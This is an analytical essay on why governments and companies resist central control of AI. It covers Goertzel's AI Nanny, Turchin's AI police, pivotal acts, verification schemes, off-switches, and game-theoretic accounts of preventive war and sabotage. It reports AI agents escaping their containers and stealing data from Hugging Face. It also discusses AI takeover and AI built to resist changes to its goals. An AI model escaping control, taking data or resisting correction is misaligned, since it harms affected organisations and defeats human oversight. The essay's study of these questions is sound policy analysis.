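# Why governments and companies resist handing control of AI to a central system

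## What central control of AI by AI would require others to give up

Central control of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving one state, company or international body the power to watch, approve or stop everyone else's AI work. Writers on AI safety have proposed versions of it since at least 2011, and in several of these another AI does the watching. Every version requires the parties under control to hand something over, ranging from a list of their computers to the power to shut those computers down. Very little of this exists yet. Accascina (2026) observes in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

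### How developers build frontier AI, and why one project worries people

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers make these models by running very large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the numbers, called weights, that make up the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, and engineers can learn very little from inspecting the weights. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone who copies them has the model.

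Central control would require others to give up control of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2. By his count, regulators of frontier AI would need to deal with only five to ten companies. *Introducing Plan A* lists Nvidia and Huawei among the few chip designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few manufacturers. Belfield finds this supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making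 AI chips have between one and three. This concentration is largely why central control looks feasible. Belfield concedes that the case for it would weaken if better algorithms made frontier training much cheaper, or if developers learned to spread training over scattered machines.

The argument that central control is necessary starts from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues reason that developers can neither specify nor fully inspect the behaviour that training produces, yet companies are building systems able to pursue long tasks by themselves. They argue that a system far more capable than people, with different goals, could permanently take power from them. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as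 human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such a system would threaten people everywhere, regardless of where it was built. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a 2023 essay, concludes that a safe AI in one laboratory protects nobody while another laboratory can still build a dangerous one. Restraint by one country would not help for long either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

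A commenter on the 2023 essay disputes the premise that one failure is enough, arguing that if a well-behaved AI came first, its owners could build enough industry and defences that a later rogue system could not threaten them. The essay answers that most people find this unrealistic, but their opinion is little evidence either way. If such defences worked, an uncontrolled project would be a local disaster, and the case for controlling everyone would lose its main support.

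Accidents so far have fallen far short of extinction, but they have harmed outsiders. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, recounts how about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their digital containers in 2026. Some broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, and took private information. The damage therefore fell on an organisation other than the one that had lost control of the agents.

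### The AI Nanny, AI police and the pivotal act

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Goertzel suggested that people might deal with dangerous technology by building a machine to supervise them. He developed the idea in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which superhuman AI makes technology advance faster than people can follow or predict. He defines an AI Nanny as a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers, intended either to prevent the Singularity forever or to delay it until humanity understands how to make it go well.

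The nanny described in the 2011 essay would connect to surveillance systems worldwide, online and in the physical world. It would control a massive number of robots and be linked to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. Its makers would program it to resist changes to its own goals, prevent any technology that could threaten its work, and avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them. They would also program it to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

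Goertzel argues from five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
2. As it advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor it themselves.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent restraint on new technology is undesirable.

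Goertzel's proposal depends heavily on the claim that the nanny would be easier to build. The nanny would hold more power than any government, and for two centuries it would have to interpret its goals as its makers meant them. Goertzel admits that nobody can specify those goals precisely and calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He defends the plan because the alternatives seem worse to him. He agrees with critics that it more or less needs a world government, and he sees two ways to get there. One party could install the nanny without permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do now.

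Alexey Turchin, who writes on risks to human survival, later described how control might be imposed uninvited using narrow AI, meaning systems that outperform people in particular fields, such as code-breaking or military planning, but lack general intelligence. In his plan, a state first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, and it must know that it has this lead. It then uses the lead to take control of the world. Next it builds a global "AI police", a surveillance system with a presence in every research centre capable of dangerous work. Last, it bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly along a safe path.

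The plan requires a state to know that it is ahead of its rivals, so it would have to spy on them before it made any open move. Turchin therefore thinks the plan would most likely start with an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, such as the US National Security Agency, or with the Chinese government. He calls the plan dangerous and possibly immoral, warns that a state that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and says he does not recommend it. He would much prefer a committee of all countries under the United Nations, though he says even that would need the AI police. He also acknowledges that the plan might be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

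The term "pivotal act" comes from the same circle of ideas. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), defines it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but would not count. One of the entry's examples is a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising. The usual illustration, which the 2023 essay credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI that melts every GPU (the kind of chip on which most AI runs) in the world. One reason supporters thought in these terms is that an AI that does one specified job and nothing else should be safer to build than one entrusted with the whole future.

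The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force or a lack of consent. Arbital also lists a large increase in human intelligence as a possible pivotal act, and that wouldn't interfere with anyone's chips. Only the pivotal acts that disable or suppress other people's AI belong in the same category as Turchin's plan, and critics have focused on those. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to relying on a single person, institution or AI system for all of it.

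### Imposed or agreed, by AI or by people

People discussing these plans often confuse whether the others consent with whether an AI or a human institution does the controlling. In a unilateral control strategy, one state or company uses its own AI to restrain everyone else's AI without their consent. In coordinated governance, several states or companies agree on rules and apply them together, with or without a central body. Centralised oversight gives a single body authority to monitor, approve or stop AI development across many countries or companies. It can come about by force or by treaty, and either people or software can do its daily work.

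Human institutions can impose control without help from AI. The US government uses export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips without China's consent. Anthropic, an American developer that wants the United States to stay ahead, calls the results highly successful.

The usual model for control by people, with consent, is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its job is verification, which means checking that parties keep an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how inspectors visit declared sites, cameras and motion detectors monitor them between visits, environmental samples reveal traces of undeclared material, and accountants track nuclear material from production to use. States accept these checks as part of a bargain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty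 of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise in return to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI. In the same speech, he said that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). These statements are compatible because they concern different cells in the table below.

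| | An AI does most of the controlling | Human institutions do the controlling |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the others' consent** | An AI Nanny that one party installs; Turchin's AI police; an AI that melts all GPUs | US export controls on chips |
| **By agreement** | An AI Nanny that the leading governments create together; a treaty that AI systems help to enforce | An inspectorate on the model of the IAEA; the treaty of Scher and colleagues |

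A treaty between the strongest states may look like an imposition to everybody else. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would start with two members, the United States and China, and sanctions against countries that held back. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have its parties help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in states that never signed. Belfield would deny advanced chips to any country without a certified system of regulation. A small state could refuse any of these arrangements, but other states would have set the consequences.

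Humans can also use AI within an arrangement they run themselves. The 2023 essay describes a scenario in which states' own well-behaved AI systems help them enforce a law on hardware, which would resemble a pivotal act with legal authority behind it. Using software as the inspector can also benefit the party being inspected. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that automated monitoring might allow closer inspection of large training runs without revealing secrets, since a program can report only whether a run broke the rules.

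### From information to an off-switch

Whatever its type, a scheme for central control requires the parties under control to give things up. Four demands recur: information, a veto over projects, the operation of their systems, and an off-switch. To see how these differ, suppose a country other than the United States and China has a national laboratory with several thousand AI chips and a model that its ministries, hospitals and army use every day. An outside body asks the country for each of the four in turn.

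A laboratory would first have to give up information. It must report its planned training runs, security measures, data centres and safety test results. According to Belfield, governments have begun to require all four from domestic developers. A laboratory can report all of this and still decide everything for itself. Some checks reveal little. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips and learns only whether each chip is in use. Evaluating what a model can do, however, may require access to its weights. This raises the transparency–security trade-off, in which an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that make the inspected party vulnerable. Arms inspectors partly address this problem through managed access, which means inspecting under negotiated limits, such as covered equipment or restricted routes, that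 protect unrelated secrets.

States hold back even on inspections. The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access, but it is voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying states can therefore decline the most intrusive inspections.

The body then asks for a **veto** over training runs. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require the coalition's authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the laboratory could keep using it but could not train its equal with the same amount of compute. Even a run one hundredth of that size would need permission. Belfield compares such approvals to the ones scientists already accept for rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments, but those come from regulators in the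 scientists' own country. The laboratory would need approval from an authority under two competing foreign powers, and would have trouble telling whether a delay was for safety or for their competitive advantage.

Giving up control over the **operation** of its systems is a heavier demand, because it affects systems the country already uses. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Those inspectors would not run the machines, but a joint project might. Belfield sketches a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would concentrate frontier training in highly secure facilities and eventually absorb the remaining projects. If the country's laboratory moved its model there, somebody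 else could decide when to update it and which users get priority when capacity runs short. The country would no longer have sovereign AI, which means AI whose data, hardware, operation and continued availability are under a country's own control.

Finally, others would have to accept an **off-switch**, a mechanism that lets an outside party disable a chip, model or service. In mid-2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Users abroad lost a service and had no say in the decision. Accascina adds that two weeks later Washington released the company's most capable model to roughly a hundred American institutions, and that European officials complained publicly about their dependence. Both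 writers use the episode to argue for international control of AI, but their accounts agree in outline.

An off-switch could be built into the chip instead of taking the form of a legal order. The laboratory would then also have to worry about a backdoor, a hidden way into a device or program that lets an outsider read data or take control. Engineers can try to show that the device contains only an off-switch, but they cannot show how the holder of the switch will behave in ten years. The overseer may sincerely promise to use it only against dangerous AI. In a war or a trade dispute, however, it would have strong reasons to threaten to use it more widely, and by then the country's hospitals and army would depend on the model. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger.

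Resistance grows along this scale mainly because the laboratory loses its ways of backing out. A government that regrets its reports can stop sending them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the IAEA had found discrepancies in its declarations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the episode as a success of detection. A government that regrets granting a veto can defy it and accept the sanctions. Once an outsider operates the machines or can switch them off, defiance may no longer be possible. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* likewise says that, even for monitoring alone, consensus becomes harder to reach as the monitoring becomes more intrusive.

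Not everyone would rank these losses in the same order. An off-switch changes nothing until someone uses it, so a laboratory that worries more about daily interference than about war might prefer it to a resident supervisor. Handing over a full copy of the weights counts as giving up information, but it could be a greater loss than a veto on one project. For a state that plans for a crisis, though, the order mostly holds, and it helps to explain why the phrase "an IAEA for AI" can mislead. The IAEA gathers information and reports. It cannot shut down a reactor, and when it finds a breach it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. Belfield's agency would stay fairly close to that model, with the denial of chips as its sanction. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also require a veto and part of the operation. An AI Nanny would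 take all of these powers at once, and an AI that melts GPUs would be using an off-switch that nobody had granted it.

The remaining questions are which governments and companies refuse such requests, why they refuse, and which refusals an overseer could address by learning less, holding less power, or asking for less.

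## Why rival states would try to stop one country or company taking control

A government that receives a request to hand over control of its AI can refuse. If it learns that another state or a company is about to take that control without asking, it may try to wreck the project while it still can. The argument for expecting this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A control system would give its owner lasting superiority over everyone else.
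2. Rivals can see the system coming before it works.
3. The owner cannot credibly promise to restrain itself once the system works.
4. Rivals therefore do better to act early than to wait.

The claim about lasting superiority is easier to defend for a control system than for advanced AI in general. Rivals can usually catch up with the country that has the best AI by continuing their own AI work, but a country with a control system could stop that work. Turchin expects a decisive advantage won with narrow AI to last perhaps a year at most, and the worldwide AI police in his plan would make that advantage more permanent.

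Rivals would also have some warning, because Americans have publicly argued for AI supremacy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese military planners would have to allow for an American plan to police other countries' laboratories, even though none of these statements describes one.

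### The commitment problem

The premise about promises comes from research on the causes of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful division of the disputed goods would leave both better off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. If the two split the goods roughly in proportion to their strength, each gets what it could expect from a war, without the destruction.

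States can fail to reach such a deal because they hide or exaggerate their strength and so disagree about who would win. Even when they agree completely about who would win, they can fail because of the commitment problem, which is that no higher authority can make a state keep its promises once it has grown stronger. Fearon stresses that this problem requires no malice or misunderstanding. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion.

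This example shows how the size of the change matters. Suppose one state is building a system to control other countries' AI, and a rival would win a conflict today with probability 0.6. What they are competing over is worth 1 in each period, and each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A conflict would reduce the rival's payoff by a one-off 1, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.0 to the rival.

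If the rival waits, its chance of winning falls in the next period and stays lower. From then on, the builder needs to offer only what the rival could get by fighting in its weakened state. The most the builder can offer now is to let the rival have everything for one period, which is worth 1.

| | Rival's chance will fall to 0.3 | Rival's chance will fall to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting now | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.0 | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.0 |
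| Value of fighting next period | 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.0 | 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5 |
| The same, seen from today | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 |
| Most the builder can give now | 1 | 1 |
| Most that waiting can be worth | 2.8 | 5.05 |

If the rival expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3, the builder can't make a believable offer close to the 5.0 the rival can get by fighting. The builder would willingly promise the rival a larger share in the future, and both would be better off if it kept that promise, but both know it will have no reason to. If the rival expects its chance to fall only to 0.55, waiting is slightly better for it than fighting, and the two can reach a deal. The tipping point is about 0.54.

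In Fearon's model, the rival attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the builder's chances of winning before and after the change, δ is the discount factor of 0.9, and c is the rival's cost of fighting. The right-hand side is 0.01. The left-hand side is 0.23 for the large change and 0.005 for the small one, so the rival attacks only in response to the large change.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that one mechanism underlies several apparently different causes of war. Bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus the sum of what each side could secure by force. If d is the share of the disputed value that fighting destroys, a very patient state gains by fighting when the shift in the probability of winning, Δ, satisfies Δ(1 − d) > d.

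Putting numbers into Powell's formula gives a rough guide to what rivals might do about AI. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, attacking is worthwhile only if the rival expects a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to justify attacking. Sabotage that destroyed only a twentieth would be worthwhile for a shift of just over five points. The theory therefore predicts sabotage in many more situations than nuclear war. It probably overstates the benefit of sabotage, though, because in the model fighting settles the matter for good, whereas engineers can rebuild a damaged data centre.

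History supports a modest version of the theory. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's military power would grow and allow it to pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Austria could not have enforced the promise. Even so, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that such motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own.

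### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to produce this kind of fear. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former head of Google, and Wang the founder of Scale AI, a data company. They criticise the "monopoly strategy", in which one project gains sole control of advanced AI. They imagine the United States gathering its AI chips and best researchers in a desert compound. Satellites could easily observe the compound, and a large share of the researchers would be Chinese nationals. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China would be in danger along with everybody else, and if they kept control, China would be at their mercy, so China would have a reason to act before the project was complete.

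Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance must expect a rival to disable its AI project. They believe that this already describes relations between the AI superpowers and that it works without a treaty, as long as everyone understands the situation.

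A rival could begin with espionage. It could then use bribed or blackmailed insiders to tamper with the model weights, or hackers to degrade the training process so that the finished AI performs badly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. If covert sabotage failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or a nearby power station. It could later escalate to missiles, although Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. A builder could try to protect its data centre by putting it underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and itself be open to sabotage.

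The proposal includes several measures to stop sabotage from growing into a war. States would tell each other in advance how they would respond to different provocations. They would put data centres far from cities and use inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. On this reasoning, Goertzel's AI Nanny would be especially provocative, because its makers would design it to suppress any technology that threatened its work.

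Critics doubt that MAIM would work or stay peaceful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that this sort of deterrence risks military escalation. The paper predicts that if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, the whole arrangement would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Better computer security, which every AI company wants anyway, would therefore make MAIM more violent.

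Some of the doubts come from RAND, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy. Rendall and colleagues list a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, among conflicting views on whether cyberattacks could work at all. They also cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about its dangers but also less likely to attack over it.

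Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and the Soviet Union and China both got the bomb. Rendall and colleagues offer the Cuban missile crisis as a counterexample, because they think the United States did accept a risk of nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining an advantage. They expect leaders to be most willing to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also warn that competition over AI could turn a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made, into a war.

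Fearon himself has questioned whether AI could produce a large enough shift. Superintelligence would bring complete dominance only if it could neutralise nuclear weapons, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, in a 2025 chapter for a RAND volume, argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, a nuclear power could refuse an overseer's orders long after losing the technological race, and would have less reason to strike early. States without nuclear weapons would have no such protection. However, a government that wrongly believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may be just as quick to attack in a crisis as one that is right.

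### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman address Americans who want to win the race to superintelligence. They grant two assumptions that racing requires, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational enough to understand this. They then argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because America's rivals would understand the advantage too.

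In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals have not noticed the importance of superintelligence. In that case they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- It keeps its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much energy, equipment and staff.
- China thinks that it might win and so prefers to keep racing. The contest is then so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

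Spying makes the difficulty worse. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears. If it cannot, it has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. War games show what players find plausible, but they are weak evidence of what governments would do.

Even a state that escaped war would face two more dangers. Gaining an advantage large enough to overwhelm a superpower probably requires the AI to improve very rapidly, which leaves little time to learn how to control it. If the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could more easily stage a coup. If a company hopes to police the world's AI, its own government therefore has as much reason to fear it as any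 foreign power does, and could seize its offices with far less risk.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, shown here from one state's point of view.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

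A state does better by holding back if its rival holds back (10 to 2) and by racing if its rival races (1 to 0). Trust is therefore enough to make holding back the better choice, unlike in the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

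The threshold is this low largely because the payoff for racing alone is only 2. If a government valued a lone victory at 9, it would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it valued that victory above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because they expect war, loss of control or a coup to spoil the victory. People who want to race usually expect to avoid all three, so the two sides disagree mainly about what winning would be like.

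Fear alone can also lead a state to build superintelligence. In another of the paper's examples, the United States estimates a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. It builds anyway because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers that outcome equally bad. If inspections could bring the estimate for China below 10 per cent, then by the same reasoning the United States should stop.

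### Speed, secrecy and unknown advantages

Supporters of unilateral control can reply that rivals may not get the chance to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers might build one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, run 10,000 copies of it, and let the copies design their successors. If this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. Most of the improvement could take place inside existing data centres, so satellite images would show nothing new.

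The reply has some force against MAIM, which requires rivals to recognise a bid for dominance in time, but it gives less reason to expect peace. States cannot bargain over large and rapid shifts in power, so a faster project gives its rivals a stronger motive to act as well as less time. A government that expects no clear warning may strike on weak evidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that rumours of fortified data centres could prompt such a strike.

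Complete secrecy has some precedent in other fields. In an online discussion of Turchin's plan, a participant who had worked in cryptography said that specialists generally considered the US National Security Agency to be 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. This participant saw no reason to think the agency had a similar lead in AI. Mathematicians can work on codes with little visible equipment, but training frontier AI takes large buildings, a lot of electricity and a supply chain that runs through several countries. Even the Manhattan Project's wartime secrecy did not stop key information from reaching the Soviet Union.

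Secrecy also makes it harder for the owner to know how it compares with its rivals, and Turchin points out that a state could have a decisive advantage without realising it. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but in 1947 the Soviet Union created doubt about how far its scientists had got by claiming, in vague terms, that the atomic secret was no longer a secret. Turchin thinks that when neither side can be sure of its advantage, both may decide not to attack.

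Both sides may also believe that they would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, as Fearon recounts, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, and outsiders underestimated how much its army had improved. Japan could not announce this because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to succeed. Rendall and colleagues regard AI strength as much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so AI is likely to bring the same problem.

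The owner of a secret control system would therefore struggle to get others to submit peacefully. Turchin suggests that the owner might need to show its enemies it could disarm them before they would accept inspections. They would dismiss too limited a demonstration as a bluff, but could work out a defence if it revealed too much.

### Distrust before anyone has the power

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that the damage starts long before a project is close to success, when a team adopts the intention to shut down everyone else. He was responding to a proposal he had heard from dozens of people for a "forcible pivotal act", in which the first group to build safe AGI would use it to destroy its competitors' hardware before one of them built an unsafe version. Critch agrees that unsafe AGI is a danger and that somebody must deal with reckless projects, but he argues that the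 first group doesn't have to do it alone. It could show neutral and influential outsiders what its AI can do and enlist their help in regulating the technology.

Critch expects the plan to affect hiring first, because the team can recruit only people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. As the team grows, its members know each other less well, and a newcomer who questions the plan starts to look like a potential defector. Other institutions become reluctant to work with the team. Employees who leave take their knowledge of the plan with them, and competitors who hear of it fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, so they hurry and take more risks. If the team succeeds, it will feel pressure to use its power before somebody stops it.

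These are Critch's predictions about how organisations behave, and he had no case to study. He noted with relief that the leading AI companies did not seem to have such plans. His account still fills a gap in the theories about states, which mostly treat a project as a single actor with a single purpose. He does think humanity should develop ways to destroy dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he thinks AI developers are the wrong people to hold them.

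Several people replied that Critch had underestimated how badly governments cooperate. Their example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The risk is easy to understand and the money at stake is small compared with AI, yet the world has not banned the research. One critic claimed, without giving a calculation, that aiming for unilateral action made success more likely by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for everyone's hostile reactions.

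The comparison with viruses weakens Critch's hope that outsiders will act once they have seen the evidence. Governments have since had a demonstration of sorts, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026, according to the headline of a *New York Times* report that Rendall and colleagues cite, Trump said that reining in AI took only a smart president.

Acting alone is not necessarily easier than negotiating with governments, because it could mean fighting them. Another participant asked what the team would do after melting the world's GPUs, since every government would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. To prevent that, the team would need an AI that could defeat every army and then govern. Such an AI might be hardly any easier to build safely than the superintelligence the plan was meant to avoid. Supporters suggested using AI-written propaganda,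 which might not anger governments, or tiny machines that destroy only chips, but they offered these as rough illustrations, not workable plans.

### Buying the rivals' consent

An owner might instead try to satisfy its rivals by sharing the benefits. In Fearon's theory, this can work only if the owner shares the right thing. A promise to share future profits has the original problem, because the owner can stop paying once nobody can force it to pay. A reliable transfer of the sources of power can work because it reduces the shift in power itself. In the worked example, the builder would have to hand over enough to keep the rival's future chance of winning above 0.54. Fearon finds a precedent in the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains to avoid a preventive war.

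For AI, the sources of power would include chips, model weights and a share in operating the control system. Giving a rival the weights would reassure it, but it would also give the rival the technology that the system is meant to restrain, and the owner would have to trust the rival's safety practices. An offer to share also does not guarantee consent. In the 1940s the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

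Concessions can also strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and war followed. A government asked to give an overseer access to its data centres may reason the same way, because what the overseer learns there would help it enforce its next demand.

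In a model of Fearon's that Powell describes, states keep bargaining when each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, even if the concessions add up to a great deal. War becomes possible when a single concession causes a jump, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. Powell finds that the jump must be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of what is at stake. States can exchange information about data centres a little at a time, with each side matching the other. An off-switch is harder to hand over gradually because an outsider either can use it or cannot.

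Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as one way to make MAIM more stable. If either government could press the switch alone, each could still stop the other, but could also shut down a harmless project out of spite. Requiring both to agree would prevent that abuse, but it would also let either government block a shutdown in an emergency.

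## Why governments refuse foreign control over the AI they run

Most governments object to outsiders controlling the AI they use, even though they will never be able to sabotage a superpower's AI project and many of them expect no war over AI. Their reasons depend mainly on whether they build frontier AI or buy it.

The United States and China build their own AI and want to keep doing so on their own terms. Almost every other country relies on suppliers in one of those two, and worries that a supplier or its government could cut off the service or tamper with it. A dependent state may therefore welcome international rules, as long as they also bind the leading states. A leading state can reject such rules and still impose its own on foreigners through export controls. China has both motives, because it trains its own models but still wants American chips to train them on.

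### What Washington rejects and what Beijing offers

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI in a speech to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." According to the UN transcript, he argued that broad regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also dismissed "so-called existential risk", the fear that AI could end humanity, as an ideological fixation.

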